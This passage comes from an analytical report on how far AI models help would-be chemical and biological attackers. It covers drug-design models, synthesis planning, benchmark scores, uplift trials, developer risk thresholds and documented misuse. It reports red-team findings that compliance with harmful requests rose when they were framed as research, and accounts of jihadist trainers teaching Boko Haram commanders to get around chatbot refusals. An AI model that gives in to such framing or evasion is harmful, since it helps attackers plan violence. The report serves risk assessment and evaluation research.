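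Toxicity is also only one of the properties weapon designers care about, and von Csefalvay notes that they may prefer a less toxic agent if they can produce it reliably. Many drug candidates also fail at large-scale production, including some that performed well in clinical trials. A deadlier formula would not have solved Aum's delivery problem.

A long list may therefore be less useful than it sounds. Suppose four of the 40,000 molecules would make practical weapons and nobody can tell which. A chemist who tried them in random order would work through about 8,000 before reaching the first of the four. At one a month, that would take nearly 670 years. A state with a thousand chemists could do the same work in about eight months, so such a list offers far more to a government than to a small group. Better software would narrow the gap. If it ruled out 99% of the useless candidates without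 losing any of the four, the lone chemist would need less than seven years.

Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, is less reassured in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2022). He argues that drug companies routinely turn predicted molecules into real ones, and he sees no reason why doing the same with toxins should be less feasible. A poison is in one respect easier to develop, because it only has to be harmful, while a drug must be safe and effective. But drug companies can buy ingredients openly and hire specialists and contractors, and a lab accident is less likely to kill their staff. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that generating so many candidate molecules so easily could speed up the development of a lethal weapon, even if the later steps remain difficult.

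AI can evidently help to design new molecules that are worth making. Since 2022, several AI-designed drug candidates have reached Phase II trials, in which doctors test whether a treatment works in patients, according to OPCW. The Japan Times' *Confronting AI's potential to create new chemical weapons* (2022) reasoned that because computers were not yet good at inventing new drugs, they were unlikely to invent entirely new kinds of chemical weapon. That reassurance no longer holds. The companies behind the AI-designed drugs still needed laboratories, staff and, even in the fastest cases, two or three years for the early stages.

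### Whether attackers need new agents

Von Csefalvay mainly objects that nobody needs a new nerve agent. VX is already as lethal as an attacker could want, and even much older agents such as mustard are effective enough. A new nerve agent would not necessarily escape detection, and he expects existing antidotes to work as well against it as against the old ones. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, told Chemistry World that current chemical weapons are so toxic that it is unclear whether deadlier ones would make a qualitative difference.

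This objection is persuasive when applied to terrorists. The groups that have tried chemical weapons failed mostly because of problems with production and delivery, and because of the police. A small group would also be taking a strange risk by choosing an agent that exists only as a prediction over one known to work.

Urbina and his colleagues also worry that a new agent might not be on the lists of chemicals that governments and suppliers watch for, and that planning software might suggest ways to make a known agent without the listed ingredients. The OPCW group shares the concern, and estimates that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls. They would be just as illegal, because the treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, but an inspector or a customs officer might not recognise one.

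Von Csefalvay concedes that bad actors would be interested in an agent that they could make without listed substances or that standard methods could not detect. In 2022 he denied that the models of the time helped with either. His denial about unlisted substances looks weaker now, because the OPCW group takes seriously the possibility that AI could find routes to warfare agents from unlisted ingredients. A state that wanted to hide a programme from inspectors would probably gain the most from such routes.

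Defenders can run the same search. The group recommends that the OPCW use AI to map the chemicals around known agents, look for routes that current controls would miss, and predict the signal an unknown agent would produce in a detector. Laboratories might then identify a new agent the first time anyone used it. The map would also be useful to an attacker, so the OPCW would have to guard it closely.

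### Planning software and robot laboratories

Chemists often plan how to make a molecule by working backwards, a method called retrosynthesis. They work out which simpler molecules could combine to form it, then how to make those, until they reach ingredients they can obtain. AI tools learn the rules from records of past reactions and propose complete multi-step routes.

The OPCW group reports that researchers and companies already use these tools. Some run on a vendor's website and others are free to download, and some vendors do little or nothing to check who their users are. The group concludes that the tools can lower the technical barriers to planning a synthesis and shorten the search for a workable route, but it does not claim that they make the synthesis itself easy. If a route had eight steps and each had an 80% chance of working as planned, the whole route would work at the first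 attempt only 17% of the time. A novice might be less able than an experienced chemist to see what had gone wrong.

Automated laboratories could take over some of the practical work. A customer of a cloud laboratory sends instructions over the internet, and robots carry out the experiment in the provider's building. The research institute RAND has counted 15 organisations that run such laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also uses each result to choose the next experiment. Self-driving laboratories are still most common in advanced research centres, although suppliers have begun to sell standard components for them.

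The group writes that combining planning software with a cloud laboratory could "in principle" let somebody design and make a complex molecule without touching the ingredients or equipment. Inspectors who look for suspicious purchases would then see only part of the activity. But the provider would have the ingredients, the product and a digital record of the order, so the attacker would have to deceive a company that could notice something was wrong. How much protection this gives depends on whether the company checks. Research laboratories also tend to work with small amounts, far less than an attack on a crowd would need.

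The group's report moves back and forth between present abilities and future ones, which the table separates.

| Technology | What the OPCW group says exists | What it expects or thinks possible |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis planning | Software proposes routes with several steps, and some vendors barely check their users | People could design harmful chemicals faster and with less expertise |
| Cloud laboratories | Commercial services run experiments for distant customers | Someone could make a dangerous molecule without handling it |
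| Self-driving laboratories | AI chooses and runs experiments, mostly in advanced research centres | Wider commercial use, including by people with little laboratory experience |
| Toxicity prediction | Models screen large numbers of chemicals quickly and often accurately | People with limited training could pick out new toxic chemicals for further study |
| AI agents | Systems coordinate several stages of design and optimisation on their own | Less need for human skill, which would make treaty violations harder to spot |

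The left-hand column is substantial, and a chemist from 2015 would find much of it remarkable, but the right-hand column has much less evidence behind it. The group's example of someone turning molecule-design software towards weapons is the 2022 experiment, in which nobody made any of the molecules. The group also cites a review of self-driving laboratories that found the safety and security concerns manageable if people remain accountable and the systems are secure against hackers.

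The forecast about human skill matters most, because lack of experience is one of the barriers that has kept people from making warfare agents. Software has already taken over part of the planning, the choice of reaction conditions and the repeated adjustments. Hands-on work has changed less outside the automated laboratories. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, concludes that specialised equipment, regulated ingredients and practical skill still limit the danger, but that AI is gradually overcoming these barriers. Skill will probably be the first barrier to weaken, because advice can replace some of it.

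## Tests of how much AI models help a would-be attacker

Researchers can measure how much of an attacker's missing knowledge and skill an AI model supplies. The cheapest method is to give the model an exam on dangerous subjects. Sending it harmful requests and grading the answers also shows whether it will help. Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. They provide the best evidence and are the only tests that measure uplift directly, but they take months and cost a lot, so there are few of them, and nearly all concern biology.

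### Knowledge questions

The usual chemistry exam is a section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that researchers released in 2024. The chemistry section has 408 questions on general chemistry, chemical synthesis and dual-use agents. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter article by osint4cbrne that criticises the testing of chemical risks, cites a 2025 technical report in which human experts scored 43.3%. The model scores below come from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

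| Who answered | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing among four options | 25% |
| Human experts | 43.3% |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 62.4% |
| Code World Model (Meta) | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 77% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 78.2% |

Lucky guesses make the gap between experts and models look smaller than it is. If people and models guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, then

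share of answers known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

By this estimate, the experts knew about 24% of the answers and GLM-5.3 about 71%. The experts probably did badly because the questions cover many specialities and a chemist knows one or two well, whereas a model was trained on text about all of them.

With 408 questions, a score near 77% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the order of the top three models means little. GLM-5.3 scores less than two points higher than Llama 4 Maverick, which came out in April 2025. Models have become much better at most other tasks since then, so scores on this exam may be close to their practical limit.

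A low score on this exam was once reassuring, because a model that got the basics wrong was unlikely to be much help to a poisoner. Now even models anyone can download score higher than the experts, so the exam no longer rules much out. High scores don't show that the models are dangerous either, and Reflection AI warns that they do not demonstrate operational capability. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. By that test, a model that could provide information about sarin would have made little difference to Aum Shinrikyo, because the group's chemists already had that knowledge.

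### Graded answers to harmful requests

For *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 leading models almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses. Around a third of the answers gave what the non-profit calls usable uplift. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway. On these figures, roughly three in four of the 43% of answers that were not full refusals would have helped an attacker.

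Tech Against Terrorism built, funded and ran the benchmark itself, and judged how much the answers helped by comparing them with what a web search easily finds. In its announcement, it does not name the graders, say how often they agreed or explain how they established what a search would find. No control group searched the web for comparison. A grader may underestimate what a determined person could find in a weekend, or credit a confident answer that would fail in practice. The figure of a third therefore reflects judgements about the text of the answers, not a measured effect on anyone's ability.

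Models refused requests about improvised chemical weapons only about a third of the time, compared with around 80% for explosives. Developers seem to have trained their models mainly to recognise the most familiar threats. But the announcement gives only the refusal rate for chemical requests, and some of the answers may have been vague or wrong. "Improvised" also suggests crude devices, which have killed few people, rather than the agents that states have produced.

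The stated purpose of a request also strongly affected whether models complied. When the testers presented a request as research without changing its technical content, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Such requests are difficult to handle because models cannot check who is asking.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. It asked only single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 uses on its list. A real attacker could ask follow-up questions or try another model. If five models each refused 57% of requests independently, all five would refuse only about 6% of them. Real models tend to refuse the same requests, so the true figure would be higher. On the other hand, the sample included two open-weight models with their safety training removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, leaving those two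 out would reduce the share of answers that were not full refusals from 43% to about 39%, so those two models do not explain the result.

Refusal rates from different tests are hard to compare. Reflection AI reports that its Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but it wrote its own test requests, which may be easier to recognise as harmful than those in other tests. A model that refuses nine in ten requests could also do more harm than one that refuses five in ten, if the request it answers is the one an attacker needs help with.

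### Trials of people with and without AI

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between problems with AI and problems with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under only one of these conditions. Participants with AI could consult several of the leading models of 2025 and compare their answers.

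Two other teams put novices in a laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make bacteria produce a harmless protein related to insulin. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, and five had only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, through eight weeks of laboratory work in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have AI and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. The AI models ran without safety filters, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

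| Trial | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: problems at a computer | Over 17% | About 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues: bacteria, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | None given |
| Hong and colleagues: three core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

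A risk ratio is one success rate divided by the other. An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but this overstates their own result slightly, because 4.16 is the odds ratio. Starting from 5%, it implies an accuracy of about 18%, or 3.6 times as high. The ends of the interval correspond to about 12% and 27%. Even the lower figure is a large improvement.

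The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices were as capable. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49%, and novices using models scored 25%. That gap will probably shrink as users gain experience or learn to defer to the models.

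AI gave no advantage on one long task for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 58%, and the group with AI scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper meant participants mainly had to read rather than search for information. The result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it suggests that AI helps people less when they already have good written guidance, as the Sydney plotters of 2017 did.

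In the laboratory, AI's advantage was much smaller and less certain. Hong and colleagues found that 69% of the AI group learned to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, compared with 55% of the internet group, and that the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked across four of the tasks. But the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group grew more confident that it would have helped.

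The Los Alamos result looks more favorable to AI, but the study had only ten participants. Four succeeded at the first attempt, three of them in the AI group. If AI had made no difference, a split at least that favorable to the AI group would still have occurred about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the comparison group's total as three, but the successes it lists add up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison less reliable. The team learned as much from watching the volunteers as from the success counts. An earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

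### "No uplift shown" and "uplift ruled out"

Hong and colleagues' main result is too uncertain to prove that AI does not help people in a laboratory. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Given a success rate of 6.6% on the internet alone, that corresponds to success rates with AI of 1.6% to 17%. Because the interval extends above 2, the trial is consistent with AI more than doubling a novice's chances, as well as with AI making them much worse.

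The trial was inconclusive because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

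The researchers got a more precise estimate by analysing all the tasks together. On a typical task, AI multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is still probably the best single estimate of how much AI helped novices with lab work in mid-2025, and it suggests that AI helped a little and was very unlikely to have tripled their chances of success.

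Whether a factor of 1.42 is reassuring depends on the weapon. If the number of attempts stayed the same, there would be 42% more successful attacks. For a weapon that kills a dozen people at a time and has killed few people so far, that would mean 42% more deaths from a small total, but the same factor would matter far more for a pathogen that could start a pandemic. AI might also encourage more people to try, and in the trial, more people with AI at least got started on the tasks.

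These results also go out of date. The models that Hong and colleagues tested were the best of mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. A 2025 test that did not show uplift is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026, but uplift already demonstrated is unlikely to disappear as models improve.

Poorly run trials can also hide an effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, recommends that researchers state what size of effect they could have detected. It also warns that people in the comparison group can use a chatbot at home, which would make the two groups look more alike. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI for studying, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

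### The one trial with chemical weapons

No published trial seems to have compared novices doing chemical work in a laboratory with and without AI. The closest is a trial of written plans, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested an Amazon model before its release. The paper lists ten earlier studies with human participants, nine of them on biology. The other, by Anthropic in 2024, covered several types of weapon and found no significant uplift among 30 experts.

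The chemical part of Amazon's trial had 137 participants. Each had taken at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject, but none had completed a degree in such a subject. The team asked them to play a lone attacker with little money and plan an attack that would injure or kill at least 100 people. Forty-seven planned with only a search engine, and 45 with the model. Another 45 planned without the model in the first session and revised their plans with it in a second. Specialists in chemistry and in terrorist operations then rated the plans without knowing which the model had influenced.

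The team would have declared a "material uplift" if the model had improved any rating by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The chemical plans did not meet this standard, and the model made them no better technically. It did improve the operational side of the revised plans, such as the chance of avoiding the police, by an amount close to the threshold. Some of that improvement may have come from the four extra hours people had to revise their plans, since no group revised its plans without AI for comparison. The lack of technical improvement is more convincing because even the extra time did not produce one.

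Specialists also judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical cases. Yet people who received this instruction wrote plans that were technically no better than those of people with a search engine. Grading only the model's answers, as in the terrorism benchmark, would have suggested that it helped a great deal. Participants may have been able to find the same information without the model, or they may have been unable to use what it gave them.

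The specialists' estimates of success are harder to accept. On average, the chemistry specialists gave plans written with the model an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and the same chance of causing at least 100 casualties. Taken literally, this means that nearly every attack that released the chemical would injure or kill at least 100 people. In Gupta and colleagues' historical comparison, 214 of 387 past chemical plots with an apparent intent to release something led to the use of a chemical, and 11 of those 214, or about 5%, caused 100 casualties or more. Many of the past plotters presumably aimed to harm fewer people than the participants did, but this can hardly explain the whole difference.

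Nobody carried out any of the plans, and nobody will. Amazon was also testing its own product, but it did publish the finding that the model gave material uplift for radiological weapons. Amazon retrained the model and added filters, and reports that the model then fell below the threshold.

### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. One with "CB-2" capabilities could in effect replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judges with some uncertainty that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It treats Claude Opus 5 the same way. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic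 called the decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

This is a stronger statement than any of the trials supports, and the difference has several possible causes. Mythos 5 and its successors are far more capable than the models in the trials. Anthropic is also judging whether help would be meaningful, which is a lower bar than whether a novice would finish the job. Its policy is also to treat a model as dangerous when it cannot show otherwise. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave serious uplift. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the model gave uplift, just as a failure to detect uplift does not show that a model is safe.

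OpenAI made a similar decision in 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company treated that product as having "High" capability in the "Biological and Chemical" domain, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company's definition of the threshold refers to biological harm, even though the domain's name includes chemistry. BGR, a technology news site, quotes a broader definition from the company, under which a High model could help novices with basic training create biological or chemical threats.

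Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a single category. Comparing the published frameworks, Gupta and colleagues find that Google DeepMind's covers an attack from development to execution, and that only Amazon's threshold explicitly depends on whether a model can reliably help people produce and use such a weapon. A model that helped one novice in fifty succeed could therefore cross another company's threshold but not Amazon's. The companies also imagine different users, from an undergraduate to a well-funded group, so the same model could be above one company's threshold and below another's.

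Grouping chemical and biological risks into one category makes it hard to learn about chemical risk specifically. If a company announces that a model has crossed its combined threshold, the model's biological capabilities alone may be the reason. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, calls on Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. The most recent automated CB-2 test the reviewers could identify, from May 2026, was an RNA sequence design task, which provides little evidence about whether a model can replace an expert chemist.

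### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

The article by osint4cbrne argues that this neglect is widespread. Developers sensibly concentrated on biology because pathogens, unlike chemicals, can spread from person to person. But they then used the results of biological tests to judge chemical risk as well. The author fears that tests designed for biology could miss improvements in a model's chemistry abilities.

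Other evidence supports the main complaint. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' tests, lists ten evaluations of weapons risk for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. Eight of the ten are about biology, the other two are general sessions with experts, and none is specifically chemical. Developers do sometimes examine chemistry, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions that model's strong chemistry capabilities, but establishing that a model is good at chemistry is only the first step in an uplift test.

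The article presents the OPCW's March 2026 report as an official acknowledgement that biological tests miss chemical risks. This part of its case is weak because the commentary it cites dates from November 2025, before the report came out.

How well results in one field predict results in the other depends on what a test measures. In Meta's report, the four models with scores in both biology and chemistry rank in the same order in each subject, but the gaps between them differ. Qwen3-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 3 percentage points lower than gpt-oss-120b in biology and 7 points lower in chemistry. That difference is within the margins of error, but Amazon's trial found a much larger one. Specialists rated the same model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and only 19% of biological ones. A developer that had tested this model only on biology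 would have badly underestimated how well it explains chemistry.

Biological trials show that novices fail to get the best answers from a model, cannot spot its mistakes, and do not always turn good answers into good work. There is no obvious reason why novice chemists would be different.

The biology trials are a worse guide to the size of the effect in chemistry. If Danzig is right that making a chemical agent depends less on hands-on skill than growing bacteria does, written advice may help more in chemistry, and the weak results from biology laboratories would understate the uplift. But other differences suggest that they overstate it. Someone making a chemical has to produce every gram, and a mistake can kill them. Biological trials do not test larger-scale production. Hong and colleagues also gave their participants an equipped laboratory and all the materials, so their trial could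 not have measured how much regulated ingredients would hinder a chemist.

An attacker's experience also affects how much AI helps. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Amazon's trial and the three biology trials all recruited novices, because most safety frameworks focus on whether a model creates new attackers. None of the four measured how much AI would help a pharmacist or an industrial chemist who turned to weapons, though such a person would already have much of the skill that novices lack.

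A laboratory trial in chemistry would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the task in such a trial must above all be safe, even when novices make mistakes. That rules out any procedure in which harmless materials could combine into something hazardous, a condition that is harder to meet in chemistry than with their bacteria. The task must also be hard enough that few people succeed without AI, and it must resemble a real attacker's work. A team could ask novices to make a harmless compound by a route about as demanding as the route to a weapon, and compare those with AI to those without. But choosing that route would take weapons expertise, and the researchers might have to keep the reasons for their choice secret.

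## Reports of attackers using AI for weapons and attack planning

Terrorists and weapons builders already use AI. The evidence comes from companies that monitor their own services, from police and courts, and from interviews with former fighters. Unlike the controlled trials, it concerns people who may intend to do harm. But nobody can compare them with a similar group that had only the internet, so the evidence shows what they tried to do with AI much better than how much AI helped.

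### From propaganda to planning

For several years, groups such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State used AI mainly to produce propaganda, including videos, memes and podcasts. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that more extremists turned to AI for research and planning in 2025. That year, an Islamic State media outlet published guidance on how to use it. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who work against online extremism, found supporters of such groups swapping prompts on the messaging app Telegram and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. In their brief for CSIS, Byman and Subrahmanian still expect propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important uses.

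Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit that tested 27 models with terrorist requests, also tracks public incidents. It has recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, covers a smaller area. Its *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

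The 70 people died in attacks by people who had used AI, but they might have died even if the attackers had not used it. Attackers also use AI in different ways. In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates. The manifesto was propaganda, and the stabbing needed no expert advice. In January 2025, a man set off a bomb in a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. Police called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*.

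The number of recorded cases will also rise because more people use chatbots. If half of all teenagers asked chatbots for everyday advice, about half of teenage plotters would probably leave chat logs for the police to find, even if the answers made no difference to any attack. But the public record misses cases, because security agencies often keep the details of a plot secret and a trial may come years after the arrest.

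Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers used to get advice and encouragement from "virtual planners", extremists in conflict zones who contacted them online. The Islamic State member who sent instructions to two brothers in Sydney in 2017 was one. Some lone attackers now turn to chatbots for the same support. Dass doesn't expect this to cause many more attacks or to make attacks more successful, because success depends on much more than information. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person can find most of the information elsewhere, but he thinks a chatbot is more dangerous than a manual because it can act as a coach. The laboratory trials give some support to both views, since AI seemed to help with individual steps but few novices finished.

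Klein also worries that, before any planning starts, a chatbot that agrees with a user's grievances may encourage him towards violence. AI would then affect intent as well as knowledge. PBS News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 after two shootings whose alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning. Chat logs can show what a suspect asked, but not whether he would have given up the plan without the answers.

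### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of an armed group using AI comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency that has split into two rival factions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings.

Former members said that both factions had set up special units to consult AI. Ordinary fighters generally could not use it, so they passed questions to commanders or to the unit, which sent back answers. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists came to train selected commanders of the faction aligned with the Islamic State. They brought laptops and taught the commanders how to get around the chatbots' refusals, and one session reportedly drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The groups used most of the well-known chatbots,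 including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and switched accounts if a company blocked one.

The units asked AI to identify captured equipment, troubleshoot weapons, suggest tactics and work out what had gone wrong after an attack. One former fighter said his group once sent 200 men and lost 60, but learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. Former members also credited AI with making their bombs more powerful. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), one told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that "AI gives you accuracy." If he was right, this kind of help would also matter for chemical weapons, since Aum Shinrikyo's chemists had repeated accidents while learning to produce sarin on a large scale.

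Former fighters may not know why their bombs improved, since the groups were also gaining experience and receiving visits from foreign jihadists, either of which could have helped. Juelich does not measure how much AI added or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. But members of both factions described AI training from different outside contacts, so the evidence that such training took place doesn't depend on one group's account. Some of the training dates from 2023, so the accounts partly concern models far weaker than today's.

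Another report from Nigeria shows how hard it is to establish uplift. Boko Haram members reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practised a lot, and used the bikes in a successful attack. Pearl (2026) comments in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that a reputable book on off-road riding would probably have helped them too.

Juelich documents only conventional uses, although some former members were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties. The units could ask a model about chemical weapons as easily as about bombs, but they would then face the same production and delivery problems that limited the Islamic State's mustard attacks.

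### Missiles, drones and procurement

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means secretly using Claude's answers to train a competing model. The six conventional-weapons cases are the most concrete evidence so far of AI doing specialist work in real weapons programmes.

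| Location of users | What they used Claude for | How far they got, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed |
| China | Specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | A proposal of over 200 pages and parts of the control software |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Tests in simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
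| China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
| Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses through third countries | Supplier searches, tender documents and requests for quotes |
| China | Collecting public information about microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials |

The group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once and gave them separate jobs, such as writing code and reviewing it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Within hours of the failed test, the group asked Claude to help find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic later banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude.

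All four groups that developed weapons already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and they mainly wanted software and documents from Claude. A language model can produce these directly but cannot make a chemical. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) likewise finds that models can write guidance code for simulated drones, but materials and manufacturing equipment remain an important constraint. The missile and drone cases are therefore a poor guide to how much AI would help someone make a nerve agent.

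The Russian procurement case is more relevant to chemical weapons, even though the goods in Anthropic's account were not chemicals. The buyer used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong and to write requests for quotes that hid the final recipient. Anthropic finds this kind of misuse especially hard to prevent because each request looks like ordinary office work. Checks on regulated chemicals might face the same problem, but they would be much harder to evade if suppliers verified their customers themselves.

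### Toxins and viruses

Chemical weapons are not one of Anthropic's seven areas. Their absence doesn't show how often people ask Claude about them, because the company chose cases that were notable or new and says they are not typical misuse. Chemical and biological weapons also overlap. Two of the five cases that Anthropic classes as biological concern toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Toxins do not spread from person to person, and they fit the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a toxic chemical.

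In one of these cases, a researcher built a catalogue of molecules from animal venoms and a program to optimise them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but some of the molecules acted on targets linked to paralysis. In the other, a researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its automatic filter to keep novices from making known weapons, so the filter let most of this work through, as intended. As in the 2022 experiment with drug-design software, the same tools could serve a drug company or a weapons programme.

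The other three cases concern viruses:

- A grant application proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute, and Anthropic's filter blocked the request.
- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filter kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company estimates that the weaker ones gave limited help, mostly clerical.
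- A user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system. It took about an hour. The filter allowed it because the plan was to weaken a virus.

All five cases involved scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude, or users who disguised their location. They may have had something to hide, or they may just have wanted the best available tool. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the cases do not show whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would look at the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and at other evidence about the country. He also points out that the American military sponsors research on dangerous diseases to protect its troops.

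Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It banned both toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions, so the bans are not evidence that either was working on a weapon. The company also examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases show that skilled people want this help and will go to some trouble to get it. The time they save could substantially help a state programme, but it would not increase the number of people who can build a weapon.

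### The ChatGPT poison requests

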